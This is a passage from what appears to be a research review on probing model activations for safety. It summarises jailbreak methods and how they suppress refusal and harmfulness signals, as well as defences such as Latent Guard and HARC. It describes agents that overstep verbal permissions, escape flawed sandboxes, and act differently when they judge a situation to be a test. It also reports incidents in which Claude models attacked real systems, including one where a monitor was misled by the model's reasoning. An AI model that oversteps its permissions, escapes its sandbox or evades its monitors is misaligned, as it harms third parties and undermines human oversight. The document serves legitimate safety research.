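In the main test, an obligation stays in force from the moment the prompt states it, but permissions often change. For example, a user may let an agent edit a folder and later tell it to stop, or may forbid it to send email while it works on one client's account but not at other times. Ravulapalli and colleagues tested simple versions of both cases, using prompts in which a later line replaced an obligation and prompts in which an obligation held only inside a stated region.

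When Pythia-1.4B answered wrongly, the probe recovered the obligation in force 30.7% of the time after one obligation replaced another and 28.4% of the time when the obligation applied only within a region, compared with 64% in the main test. Ravulapalli and colleagues describe the two lower figures as near the baseline for tests of matched difficulty. That baseline depends on how many obligations the prompt lists, so it need not be 12.5%. Explaining in the prompt that later lines replace earlier ones did not improve accuracy, which was 22.1% with the explanation and 24.9% without it.

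This suggests that the model's activations often lacked the current rule in a form a linear probe could read, which would leave steering without a reliable target. But Pythia-1.4B is small and was not trained to follow instructions. A stronger model might track changing permissions much better, though these figures are little help in estimating how much better.

Instructions from different people can also conflict. Suppose a company's standing instructions forbid an agent to issue refunds, and a user later asks for one. The company's instructions should take precedence here, whereas in the replacement test the later instruction should. To represent what is currently permitted in both cases, a model has to track who gave each instruction as well as when. A probe trained only on cases where the latest instruction takes precedence might learn to detect recency, and would then wrongly classify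 the refund as permitted.

### Why other attempts at correction failed

Two earlier studies had much less success in using decoded information to correct a model. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 400 descriptions of patients and messages from patients, 144 of which involved a hazard needing urgent attention. Qwen 2.5 7B detected 65 of the hazards (45%), while a probe on its activations distinguished hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982.

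They then tried to correct the missed hazards. Besides Qwen, they used Steerling-8B, a model whose computation passes through 33,732 named medical concepts that a researcher can adjust. The table shows the results.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B: suppress concepts linked to the hazard | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling-8B: suppress random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
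| Qwen: raise sparse autoencoder features linked to hazards | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: shift layer 22 towards successful detections | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Qwen: shift layer 23 the same way, at the highest strength | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The last method did best but left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected. The concept edits did no better than random changes, and the autoencoder edits changed no outcomes even at double strength.

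The gap between what the model encoded and what it output is probably smaller than the probe's score suggests, because the probe may have used the style of the text as well as the medical danger. Physicians wrote half of the cases, and these contained 132 of the 144 hazards. Most of the harmless cases were real messages from patients. A classifier that only separated physician-written cases from patient messages would reach an AUROC of about 0.83.

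In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tried to correct false answers to 500 trivia questions in seven models with up to 7 billion parameters. They took the average difference between activations for right and wrong answers and added it at one layer just before the answer began. They tried six strengths, in both directions. No edit turned a wrong answer into a right one in any model.

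Roy and colleagues suggest that the direction may accompany false answers without causing them, or that an edit at one layer and one position may be too crude. The probes were fairly weak, with AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.73, and in the five largest models, the model's confidence in its own words was a better sign of error. The lack of any corrections is surprising because even a random direction corrected 7 of 79 errors in Basu and colleagues' study, so the edits may have barely changed the answers.

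Steering specifies the answer more precisely in the obligation task than in the medical and trivia tasks. A direction for "more truthful" does not identify which of many possible answers is true, and no direction can supply a fact the model never learned. In the obligation task, the right word is in the prompt, and each edit points from one particular word to another. Ravulapalli and colleagues also chose the layer by testing it on failures. They did not run their method on the medical or trivia questions, so it is unclear which of these differences matters most.

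A safety rule such as "Do not delete the accounts" falls somewhere between these tasks. It appears in the prompt, like an obligation, but the agent also has to recognise that a particular command would delete the accounts, which is more like noticing a hazard in a patient's message.

### Instructions that act through several layers

Steering at a single layer may also miss part of an instruction's effect. Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (*Patches of Nonlinearity*, 2026) studied pairs of tasks that share a question but need different answers, such as giving an adjective's opposite or its comparative form. They recorded the activations at the last token of the instruction and copied them into a run where a filler token replaced the instruction. If the model then ranked the right answer higher, those activations carried useful information about the task.

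Copying from two layers at once often helped more than the sum of their separate effects. In a hypothetical example, copying from either layer alone might raise the right answer's score by 1, while copying from both raises it by 5. The pattern was statistically significant for every model and task tested. A researcher who edited only one layer could see a small effect and wrongly conclude that the layer hardly mattered.

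A linear probe could tell the paired tasks apart with more than 98% accuracy, even with 200 rewordings of each instruction. This was also true of base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that such training adds the ability to use the instruction to select later computations, much as the Othello network selects between two sets of rules.

Their evidence for selection comes from tracing which attention heads took part in producing the answers. The active heads were similar across tasks in the early layers and differed in the later ones. The tracing covered only models with about one billion parameters and included no interventions on the heads, so the account is plausible but less secure than the one for Othello. It would explain how a model can represent an instruction in a perfectly decodable form and still ignore it.

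Many agents now write out their reasoning before they act, so a rule can also influence the action through that reasoning. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that this reasoning made the agent's preferred action better match the situation decoded by a probe, even though the probe decoded that situation less precisely. Replacing the start of the reasoning, or inserting a single suggested action, strongly changed the agent's preference.

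### Robots that reach for the usual object

Robots provide a clear test of whether an instruction controls an action, because an observer can see which object the robot picks up. The robot policies in these studies are networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Some, called world action models, also learn to predict how the scene will change.

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, tested four such policies in simulated scenes the policies had been trained on. Given the request that normally came with each scene, the policies succeeded at least 98% of the time. Jiang and colleagues then left the scene unchanged and asked for a different object that was visible and within reach. The robot still went for the usual object in 86.5–98.3% of trials, and for the requested one in only 0.5–13.0%. Two of the policies behaved similarly on real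 robots.

Linear probes accurately recovered the requested object from the activations. The instruction also had some influence, because replacing the whole instruction with a random sentence cut one policy's success in these scenes from 98.2% to 64.9%. During training, the scene alone was enough to predict the right object, so training did little to teach the policies to follow the instruction over the scene.

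*Beyond Linear Decodability* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) reports a more hopeful result on the same problem, in which decodability and obedience increased together. The study compared a world action model that mostly ignored instructions with a copy trained on scenes where different instructions required different actions. Averaged over layers, a probe identified the requested object with 51.5% accuracy in the original, barely above guessing, and 77.5% in the copy. The success rate on new scenes rose from 11% to 48%.

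Ji and colleagues propose that the instruction competes with a habit of favouring one object, here called B. They assume that an instruction adds a signal I to the part of the image showing the requested object, while the habit always adds a signal P to the part showing B. If a and b stand for how the two objects look, the activations are as follows.

| Instruction | Activation at A | Activation at B |
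|---|---|---|
| "Pick up A" | a + I | b + P |
| "Pick up B" | a | b + P + I |

Subtracting B's activation from A's gives a − b − P + I when the instruction is to pick up A, and a − b − P − I when it is to pick up B. Half the difference between these results is the vector I. At one layer of the model OpenWAM, the vector I had a length of 3.4, while the remaining part, a − b − P, had a length of 26.1.

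Ji and colleagues then added 32 times I to the activations at the requested object. This raised OpenWAM's success rate on a set of picking tasks from 3.8% to 53.0% without any training. Moving the habit's signal from the usual object to the requested one worked about as well (50.8%). These results show that later layers respond to both signals. But the researchers had to specify which part of the image showed the requested object, so they supplied some of the information that the policy was supposed to get from the instruction.

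They also strengthened the signal through training. They attached small linear classifiers to three layers, trained the whole network so that the classifiers could identify the requested object, and removed them before using the robot. Across a wider set of tasks, OpenWAM's success rate rose from 5.1% to 65.1%, and the length of I grew from 3.4 to 14.1 with little change in its direction. Joint training with a board probe had not protected chess networks from attack, perhaps because that training acted only on the last layer, whereas the robot classifiers also improved earlier layers, whose output the rest of the network could still use.

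After the extra training, OpenWAM still carried out the old task in 11.4% of trials, down from 80.9%, and its success on the original tasks fell from 94.0% to 89.2%. In scenes left out of that training, it followed the new instruction 49.6% of the time.

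## Harmfulness and refusal inside chat models

The previous section covered instructions given with each task. Chat models also learn during training to refuse requests for harmful help, such as instructions for making a weapon. Refusal is the closest thing they have to an internal "forbidden", because a model may refuse even when it could write the answer and no outside filter would stop it. But these refusals cover broad kinds of content, so they do not determine whether a particular user has allowed an agent to take a particular action.

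In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues traced refusal largely to one direction in the activations. Removing that direction effectively stopped chat models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, but steering along any of them led to much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

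The refusal direction could represent whether a request is harmful, or only whether the model will refuse it. If it represents only refusal, a guard (a monitor that flags harmful requests) that relies on it would usually miss requests that trick the model into answering.

### Two positions in the prompt

A chat prompt ends with a few fixed tokens that mark where the model's reply begins. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared activations at two positions where the model has read the whole request, the last token of the request itself and the last of these fixed tokens. They located two clusters of activations, one for harmful requests that the model refused and one for harmless requests that it accepted. They then checked which cluster was usually nearer when the model wrongly accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one.

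| Request | Nearer cluster at the end of the request | Nearer cluster just before the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
| Harmless but refused | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

The activations at the end of the request followed its harmfulness, while those just before the reply followed the model's behaviour.

The "harmful but accepted" group is a weak point in this comparison. At the first position, Zhao and colleagues sorted requests by how models replied when the prompt lacked the fixed tokens. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) repeated this with 18 models and found that removing the tokens reduced refusals mainly by making replies incoherent. In Llama-3-8B, the "accepted" group grew from 39 to 226 requests, mostly without the model actually complying.

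Mishra and colleagues also devised a better test, which supports the separation. It pairs prompts that model A refused and model B answered with prompts that B refused and A answered. For each model, the test measures the share of pairs in which the prompt it refused has the higher harmfulness score, then adds the two shares and subtracts 1. If both models' scores depend only on the request, the result is zero. For example, if both models score the prompt A refused higher in 70% of pairs, they score the prompt B refused higher in the other 30%. If each model's scores follow its own decisions, the result is positive. Across pairs of models, the median was 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 just before the reply, compared with 0.45 when the harmfulness score was replaced by the model's own probability of opening with a refusal.

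### Asking the model about the request

Zhao and colleagues derived a steering direction from the clusters at each position. In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions were about 84 degrees apart (a cosine similarity of about 0.1). But adding either direction to a harmless request made the models refuse it, so refusals alone could not show that the two directions represent different things.

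Zhao and colleagues therefore followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". A harmful request would normally lead to a refusal, but here the correct answer is "Certainly". They illustrate the results with two requests.

| Request | Without steering | Steering along the harmfulness direction | Adding the refusal direction |
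|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | "No" | "Certainly" (direction added) | "No" |
| Make a bomb | "Certainly" | "No" (direction subtracted) | "No" |

The result for the harmfulness direction is convincing. Adding the direction makes the model refuse an ordinary request but answer "Certainly" here, so the direction can't simply promote words of refusal.

The refusal direction is harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues take the unchanged answer about the cake as a sign that the model still judges the request harmless. But the same direction also changes the answer about the bomb to "No", so it may promote that word whatever the request. The cake would then get a "No" even if the model's judgment had changed. In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a co-author suggested that the direction may be shallow, directly eliciting words the model has learned to use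 when it refuses.

### Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues used the activations at the end of the request to build a guard called Latent Guard. At each layer, it calculates

cos(h, μ₊) − cos(h, μ₋),

where h is the activation, μ₊ is the average activation for harmful requests and μ₋ is the average for harmless ones. It flags the request if the average over all layers is zero or higher. For example, if the similarities are 0.80 and 0.70 at one layer and 0.60 and 0.64 at another, the differences are 0.10 and −0.04. Their average is 0.03, so Latent Guard flags the request.

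Zhao and colleagues compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3, a separate 8-billion-parameter model trained to detect unsafe content. On prompts that had gotten Qwen2 to answer harmful requests, Latent Guard was right 75% of the time and Llama Guard 3 was right 17.8% of the time. They report that Latent Guard's performance was comparable to or better than Llama Guard 3's across different types of attack. When they fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests, the harmfulness signal remained largely unchanged.

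Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, also found that small models from four families still represent harmfulness after the refusal direction is removed from their weights. The removal changed the AUROC of a probe for harmful requests by at most 0.003. Such probes worked on base models too, so much of the signal probably comes from pretraining rather than chat training.

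On plain requests, however, Llorente-Saguer found Latent Guard much weaker than Llama Guard 3. At a 1% false-alarm rate, Latent Guard caught 57.6% of harmful requests and Llama Guard 3 caught 93.2%. Their AUROCs were much closer, at 0.959 and 0.994. The persuasion result doesn't show which guard is better, because accuracy on harmful prompts alone ignores false alarms, and a guard can raise it by flagging more prompts of every kind.

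### How adversarial prompts change the two signals

An adversarial prompt presents a harmful request in a way meant to stop the model from refusing. Latent Guard could still detect the request if the prompt only weakens the connection between harmfulness and refusal, but it would miss the request if the prompt also makes it look harmless in the activations.

Zhao and colleagues found that adversarial prompts generally suppressed the refusal signal, while the harmfulness signal remained high for some of them. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, found that three broad types of successful attack on Llama-3.1-8B affected the two signals differently. Giving the model a persona lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal high. Rewording the request lowered the harmfulness signal but left the refusal signal active. The model still answered these reworded requests, so an active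 refusal signal evidently doesn't guarantee a refusal. Disguising the request as code lowered both signals. The pattern was less clear in Qwen2.5-7B, where one analysis found moderate to high values of both signals for persona and reworded prompts.

*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026) found that effective attacks lowered the harmfulness signal in most models, though much less in MPT 7B. The size of the drop did not clearly predict success. One attack worked about 96% of the time on Qwen1.5 14B but lowered the signal relatively little.

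The three studies differ in what they tested and measured.

| Study | Models | Attacks | Measure of harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Llama 2, Llama 3, Qwen2 | Added suffixes, persuasion, prompt templates | Which cluster the activation is nearer to |
| Chua and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | Personas, rewording, code | Position along the harmfulness direction |
| Ball and colleagues | Seven chat models | 26 types, applied to 352 requests | Change from the same request without the attack |

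Some of their disagreement comes from these measures. Suppose plain harmful requests score 0.7, harmless ones score 0.1, and the boundary between the clusters is 0.4. If an attack lowers a harmful request's score to 0.5, Ball and colleagues would correctly record a drop, and Zhao and colleagues would correctly find the request still on the harmful side.

Ball and colleagues' measure of harmfulness may also include some of the refusal signal. They checked their harmfulness direction by showing that it made models refuse harmless questions, but the refusal direction does that too. They repeated the analysis with a direction averaged over the whole prompt, because activations near the end of a prompt can encode the decision to refuse. This made the drops smaller in every model except MPT 7B.

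Still, they have causal evidence that the lost signal matters. For each type of attack, they averaged the change it made to the activations, then subtracted this vector from the activations while a model processed attacks that had previously succeeded. They repeated the test after removing the harmfulness direction from the vector. The table shows how often the attacks still worked in five of the models.

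| Model | Full vector | Harmfulness direction removed | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3% | 48.0% | 66.2% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 29.6% | 61.3% |
| MPT 7B | 4.5% | 6.6% | 71.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 58.3% | 80.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.5% | 35.4% | 85.3% |

In four of these models, much of the protection came from restoring the harmfulness signal. But vectors without that signal still protected the models better than random vectors did, so the attacks must also have changed something else. In MPT 7B, nearly all of the protection came from reversing that other change.

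The type of attack probably explains more of the disagreement. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026), the model's internal distinction between harmful requests and matched harmless ones stayed strong at the request but weakened where the reply begins. Reversing selected changes at that point restored refusals. This agrees with Chua and colleagues' result for personas. Placing a plainly stated request in a fictional context may mainly weaken refusal, while rewording or disguising the request may also weaken the harmfulness signal. The division isn't strict, since persona attacks also lowered the harmfulness signal in Ball and colleagues' study.

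### Training the two signals to rise together

Chua and colleagues' defence, HARC (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling), fine-tunes a model so that harmful requests activate both signals. It measures harmfulness at the end of the request, p(harm), and refusal just before the reply, p(ref), as cosine similarities with the two directions. The penalty for a harmful request is

max(0, m − p(harm)) + max(0, m − p(ref)),

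where m is a target level. Suppose m is 0.5 and a request gives a harmfulness value of 0.6 and a refusal value of 0.1. The first term is zero and the second is 0.4, so training raises the refusal signal. For a harmless request, the penalty is the sum of any positive values.

HARC applies similar penalties to the average activation over the first 32 tokens of the reply. Chua and colleagues found that the harmfulness signal often returns there, even when it did not appear at the end of the prompt. Two further terms train the model to write refusals and to keep its replies to harmless requests close to the original model's.

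The penalty treats the two signals separately, despite the method's name, so any connection between them arises indirectly. The two directions still became much more similar in the layers that HARC trained. The table shows how often attacks succeeded before and after training.

| Type of attack | Llama-3.1-8B before | After | Qwen2.5-7B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated rewording | 47.0% | 6.0% | 74.8% | 14.0% |
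| Persuasion | 65.5% | 1.0% | 72.8% | 4.0% |
| Fictional scenarios | 24.5% | 1.0% | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| Code | 35.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% | 34.0% |
| Average | 43.0% | 9.2% | 63.2% | 13.3% |

HARC also reduced refusals on one test of harmless requests that sound harmful, from 10.9% to 3.5% in Llama and from 9.1% to 2.6% in Qwen. Another defence, RepBend, cut the success rate of attacks on Qwen to 1.9% but made Qwen refuse every request in the same test.

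Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data left average attack success at 15.7% in Llama and 25.7% in Qwen, and more than doubled refusals of harmless requests. HARC's advantage may come only partly from the penalties on the two signals, because the ordinary fine-tuning also lacked the term that preserves replies to harmless requests.

Code attacks remained difficult to defend against because they activate neither signal much at the end of the prompt, so the training has little to strengthen. HARC is also vulnerable to retraining, since about 160 harmful examples were enough to undo it. The harmfulness signal survived fine-tuning in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, so it may be more durable than its connection to refusal. Chua and colleagues did not test HARC against prompts designed by attackers who know how it works.

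### What this means for a guard

If attacks only suppressed refusal, a guard that reads harmfulness at the end of the request should catch many requests that the model fails to refuse. Mishra and colleagues tested this on 15 models with 2,248 prompts, reworded to make harmful requests look more innocent and harmless ones more suspicious. They set each guard's threshold so that it flagged the same share of harmless prompts as the model refused, typically about 4.5%.

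| Detector | Harmful prompts caught (median) |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | 32% |
| Latent Guard at the end of the request | 23% |
| Latent Guard just before the reply | 44% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 40% |

Latent Guard caught nearly twice the share when it read the model just before the reply, but its score then largely matched the model's decision to answer or refuse, including its mistakes. One harmless prompt asked for synonyms that the user could "murder" in an essay. Llama-3-8B answered it, and Latent Guard raised a false alarm only when reading at the end of the request. With Gemma-3-12B, which refused the prompt, the false alarm came only from the reading just before the reply.

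The harmfulness signal was more useful against persuasion. Models refused only 4.7% of the harmful prompts that used persuasion, while most detectors that read activations caught more. The best one, which read them at the end of the request, caught 26%. This supports Zhao and colleagues' claim that a model can represent a prompt as harmful without refusing it, but even the best detector would miss about three-quarters of these prompts.

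If an attack suppresses the harmfulness signal, lowering the detector's threshold helps only until harmless requests start to trigger the detector too. Attackers can also target the signal deliberately. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports on a probe that blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts but none of 300 prompts from an attack that adapted to the defences.

A guard could instead read the activations for the reply. In Chua and colleagues' study, the harmfulness signal returned strongly in those activations for persona and reworded prompts, and moderately for code. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) found a related signal in diffusion language models, which refine a whole reply in stages instead of writing it word by word. A classifier that read the activations at the reply's positions before the model filled them in gave a median score of 0.998 when the model complied with a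 harmful request, and 0.008 when it refused a harmless one. The signal therefore mostly followed the harmfulness of the request, although some refusals of harmless requests also scored highly.

In an ordinary chat model, a guard that waits for this signal has to hold back the first words of each reply until it has checked them. It would also need a lower threshold to catch requests disguised as code, which would probably cause more false alarms.

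## Whether agents keep to permissions given in words

Language-model agents get most of their permissions from ordinary sentences, and their tools usually let them do more than those sentences allow. For example, an agent asked to suggest which emails to delete may also be able to delete them.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, built a benchmark to measure how often agents overstep such requests. They collected 44 documented cases of overstepping from sources such as news reports, online forums and research papers, and rebuilt them as simulated tasks. They then varied the setting, the stakes and the pressure on the agent to expand the set to 286 tasks in ten areas, including finance, healthcare and travel.

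### A test that leaves the forbidden path open

Each task consists of a user's request, criteria for completing it, and a list of actions that count as overstepping. The simulation does not block these actions, but the agent can always complete the task without them. The agent can also message a simulated user, who refuses any listed action the agent proposes but never warns the agent unprompted.

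The agent is not supposed to see anything that reveals which actions are on the list. It has to infer the limit from the request and the situation, so the benchmark tests whether the agent understands the limit as well as whether it obeys it.

Zhang and colleagues apply 14 kinds of pressure to agents. Five come from the user's own instructions or settings, such as a vague request or an old instruction that no longer applies. Seven are ordinary features of the agent's surroundings, such as a slow approved procedure next to a quick forbidden one, or a person without authority who insists that an action is fine. The last two are attacks, in which an outsider plants a command telling the agent to exceed its permissions or forges a policy that seems to allow it.

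One task works as follows:

1. **Request.** The user asks the agent to find out why a program won't compile and to consult a forum.
2. **Completion.** The agent succeeds if it reports the correct fix.
3. **Overstepping.** The user has not authorised the agent to post from the user's account, so a forum reply is on the list.
4. **Result.** In one run, the agent posted a reply containing sensitive code, then gave the user the correct fix. The benchmark records that it completed the task and overstepped.

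The reply would count as overstepping even if the code had been harmless. An action mask that removed the posting tool would have prevented the reply, but another user might want the agent to post, so someone would have to set the mask separately for each request.

### How often agents overstepped

Zhang and colleagues tested four models at two levels of reasoning effort. They ran each in three harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and standing instructions. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness. The table shows averages over the three harnesses.

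| Model | Tasks completed | Overstepped, low effort | Overstepped, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.7% | 17.0% | 13.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95.1% | 16.2% | 19.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.1% | 19.7% | 19.6% |
| GLM 5.3 | 94.8% | 24.1% | 23.2% |

More reasoning made GPT-5.6 Sol overstep its permissions less and Claude Sonnet 5 overstep more, but it had almost no effect overall. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressure (23.5%) than under attack (17.6%). Whether the forbidden action would cause direct harm made no clear difference.

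Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one of them. That probably overstates the risk in everyday use, because they built every task around a known kind of failure and added pressure. But the score counts only the listed actions, so it may have missed other ways agents overstepped.

The researchers also ran 30 of the tasks three times with every combination of model, effort and harness. In 24.3% of cases, the agent overstepped in at least one of the three runs. With an independent 19.2% chance of overstepping in each run, the figure would have been about 47%. Agents therefore seem to repeat the same mistake on the same task rather than overstep at random.

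Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. But in 214 of the 313 runs where an agent both asked a question and overstepped, it asked only after overstepping. Asking earlier might have prevented some of these violations. However, more cautious agents may both ask more and overstep less, in which case making an agent ask would reduce overstepping by less than the 7.6-point difference between the two groups.

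### When permission depends on the facts

An agent can also break a rule because it has misjudged its situation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. In these exercises, a model has to break into a target computer and retrieve secret data. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them.

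The prompts did not list which systems were in scope. Logging in with a stolen password was permitted on a machine built for the exercise but forbidden on a stranger's, even though the command might be the same. To stay within its permission, a model therefore had to work out whose machine it had reached.

In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and one leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's live database. In its written reasoning, the model mostly described the internet as simulated.

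Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run in isolation. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system, while the model clearly did so in its reasoning for only about 1% during the original run. The model could evidently recognise the evidence, but seldom did so during the task.

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that a company was real but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable and had nearly the same name as the fictional target. Anthropic replayed parts of this run with new evidence added.

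| Evidence added | Replays in which the model acted on the real site |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Record showing a business registered years earlier | 67% |
| Notice on the site that access is not permitted | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| Operator's note that access is prohibited | 0% |

Evidence about authorisation made a difference, but evidence that the company was real did not, since the model was already treating it as real. This suggests that a mistaken assumption about permission was an important cause of the attack.

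Mythos 5's behaviour is harder to explain as a factual mistake. Anthropic replayed the moment before the model committed to uploading the package and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model reasoned that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead about 45% of the time, as often as before. It abandoned that route completely only when a line of output explicitly identified the host as being on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

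Outside checks can fail in the same way. A monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning flagged only about 1% of its actions, because the reasoning led the monitor to treat them as if nothing real was at stake. It flagged about 50% when the reasoning was removed.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate exercise in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model still took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs.

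### Missing the limit or acting against it

An agent's behaviour alone does not show whether it failed to represent a limit or represented the limit and acted against it. In the forum task, the agent that posted the reply may have taken the request to include posting, or its activations may have encoded the limit without restraining its action, as with the obligations that probes recovered from models' wrong answers.

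Questioning the agent also does not establish whether it already represented that it lacked permission. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.7 whether it was authorised to access the real company's system, it said yes 75% of the time. When asked next who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company, the model always answered that it did not have permission. It may have already represented this, or it may have worked it out only when asked the follow-up question.

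Anthropic also reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when three of its own turns came in between. The reminder was still in the model's input, but the later activations may have represented the limit less clearly, or they may have represented it just as well while the model's recent actions had more influence on what it did next.

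Anthropic looked for direct evidence using a tool that translates activations into written descriptions. Of the 234 steps at which Mythos 5's reasoning explicitly called the environment simulated, 44 (19%) had descriptions containing a signal that the environment was real. The descriptions can contain made-up content, and Anthropic treats this result as inconclusive on its own and only weak evidence that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. The result also doesn't show whether the model represented the attack as forbidden, because the signal concerned only whether the systems were real.

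### Agents in weakened sandboxes

A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts which files, tools and networks an agent can reach. If the sandbox has a flaw, the agent's own restraint matters. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic gives models routine tasks in deliberately flawed sandboxes, with something useful left outside. A Chinese news report, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), gives further details. The test covers more than 1,700 scenarios in 26 flawed sandboxes, all inside a stronger sandbox that protects real systems. The tasks never authorise the agent to leave.

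The results depend heavily on what counts as a violation. Recent models, including Mythos 5.2, reached or tried to reach outside resources in 21–32% of scenarios. The strictest measure counts only cases where the model used outside resources without reasonable grounds to think it was authorised. On that measure, 杨 reports rates of 25.8% for Mythos 5, 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 0.6–1.6% for the newer models.

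When the prompt described the sandbox, stated its restrictions and told the model to stop and report if it lacked permission, models tried to reach outside the sandbox 68–96% less often. For the newest models, the rate fell to about 2% or less. Many of the original attempts may therefore have happened because nobody had stated the limit, although a written rule could also work by making the model give more weight to a limit it had already inferred.

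Part of the improvement in newer models could be specific to tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes a figure from the system card Anthropic published for Mythos 5.2. In 43% of transcripts from a separate audit, internal readings indicated that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. According to cheema, the card gives little indication of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

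### Rules that no check of single actions can enforce

Anthropic also tested a guard called auto mode, which checks each action before it runs. Such guards can stop many violations, but *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) shows that approving actions one at a time cannot enforce every policy, even if each decision is correct.

Some violations come from several actions in a run that are allowed individually but not together. For example, a user might let an agent share any one of several personal details with a company, but not all of them together. A guard can enforce this limit only if it tracks what the agent has already shared. In a live test, an agent exceeded the user's consent through such combinations in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that checked only whether actions fitted the user's intent did not measurably reduce these violations, but one that tracked the combination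 eliminated them.

Other violations are visible only when someone compares separate runs. Pandey and colleagues describe a scheduling assistant that may share when its user is free but must not let the reasons for busy times affect what it offers.

| Reason for Tuesday's appointment | Day the assistant offers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary meeting | Wednesday |
| Confidential interview | Thursday |

Each message is acceptable on its own because it offers a day when the user is free and gives no reason. But if the assistant consistently behaves this way, the confidential reason is affecting which days it offers, and a colleague who noticed the pattern could infer something about the interview.

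The policy requires any two runs with the same request and the same authorised information to disclose the same things. A single run always matches itself, so it can't violate the policy alone. A guard that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm must therefore approve every run and miss every violation of this kind, however capable it is. Masking forbidden actions wouldn't help either, because offering Wednesday and offering Thursday are both permitted.

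Pandey and colleagues tested nine language models as judges. The judges almost always approved the individual actions in such a violation, but flagged the violation when they saw both runs together. None of the six guard systems the researchers surveyed compares runs.

An engineer could test whether the assistant's offers change between calendars that differ only in the reasons for busy times. A difference in one pair might be a coincidence, so the engineer would need many runs, and even those would give only statistical evidence. A guard could block every message after the assistant has read the reasons, but this would stop many harmless ones. For scheduling, giving the assistant only the free and busy times is simpler, because it then has no confidential reasons to reveal.

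## Activation probes as safety monitors

Activation probes monitor a model's activations instead of its words or actions. They need little extra computation because the model produces the activations anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that its probes use less than a ten-thousandth of the computation needed to have a language model check each request. The findings informed the probes that Google has deployed on its Gemini language models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

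Like Latent Guard, a probe used this way needs only decodable information, because ordinary software does the blocking.

### From a score to a block

While the model processes a prompt, the probe turns the activations X into a score f(X) + b. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts this score into a number between 0 and 1, and the software raises an alarm if

σ(f(X) + b) > τ,

where τ is a threshold that the developer chooses. A score of 1.5, for example, becomes about 0.82, which raises an alarm if τ is 0.8 but not if it is 0.9.

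When the probe raises an alarm, the software can refuse the request, stop the reply, hold back a command or send the exchange to a reviewer. These steps prevent a violation only if the software withholds the model's output until the probe has scored it. A later review may help the developer ban a user or fix a fault, but by then the forbidden action has happened.

### Why most alarms can be false

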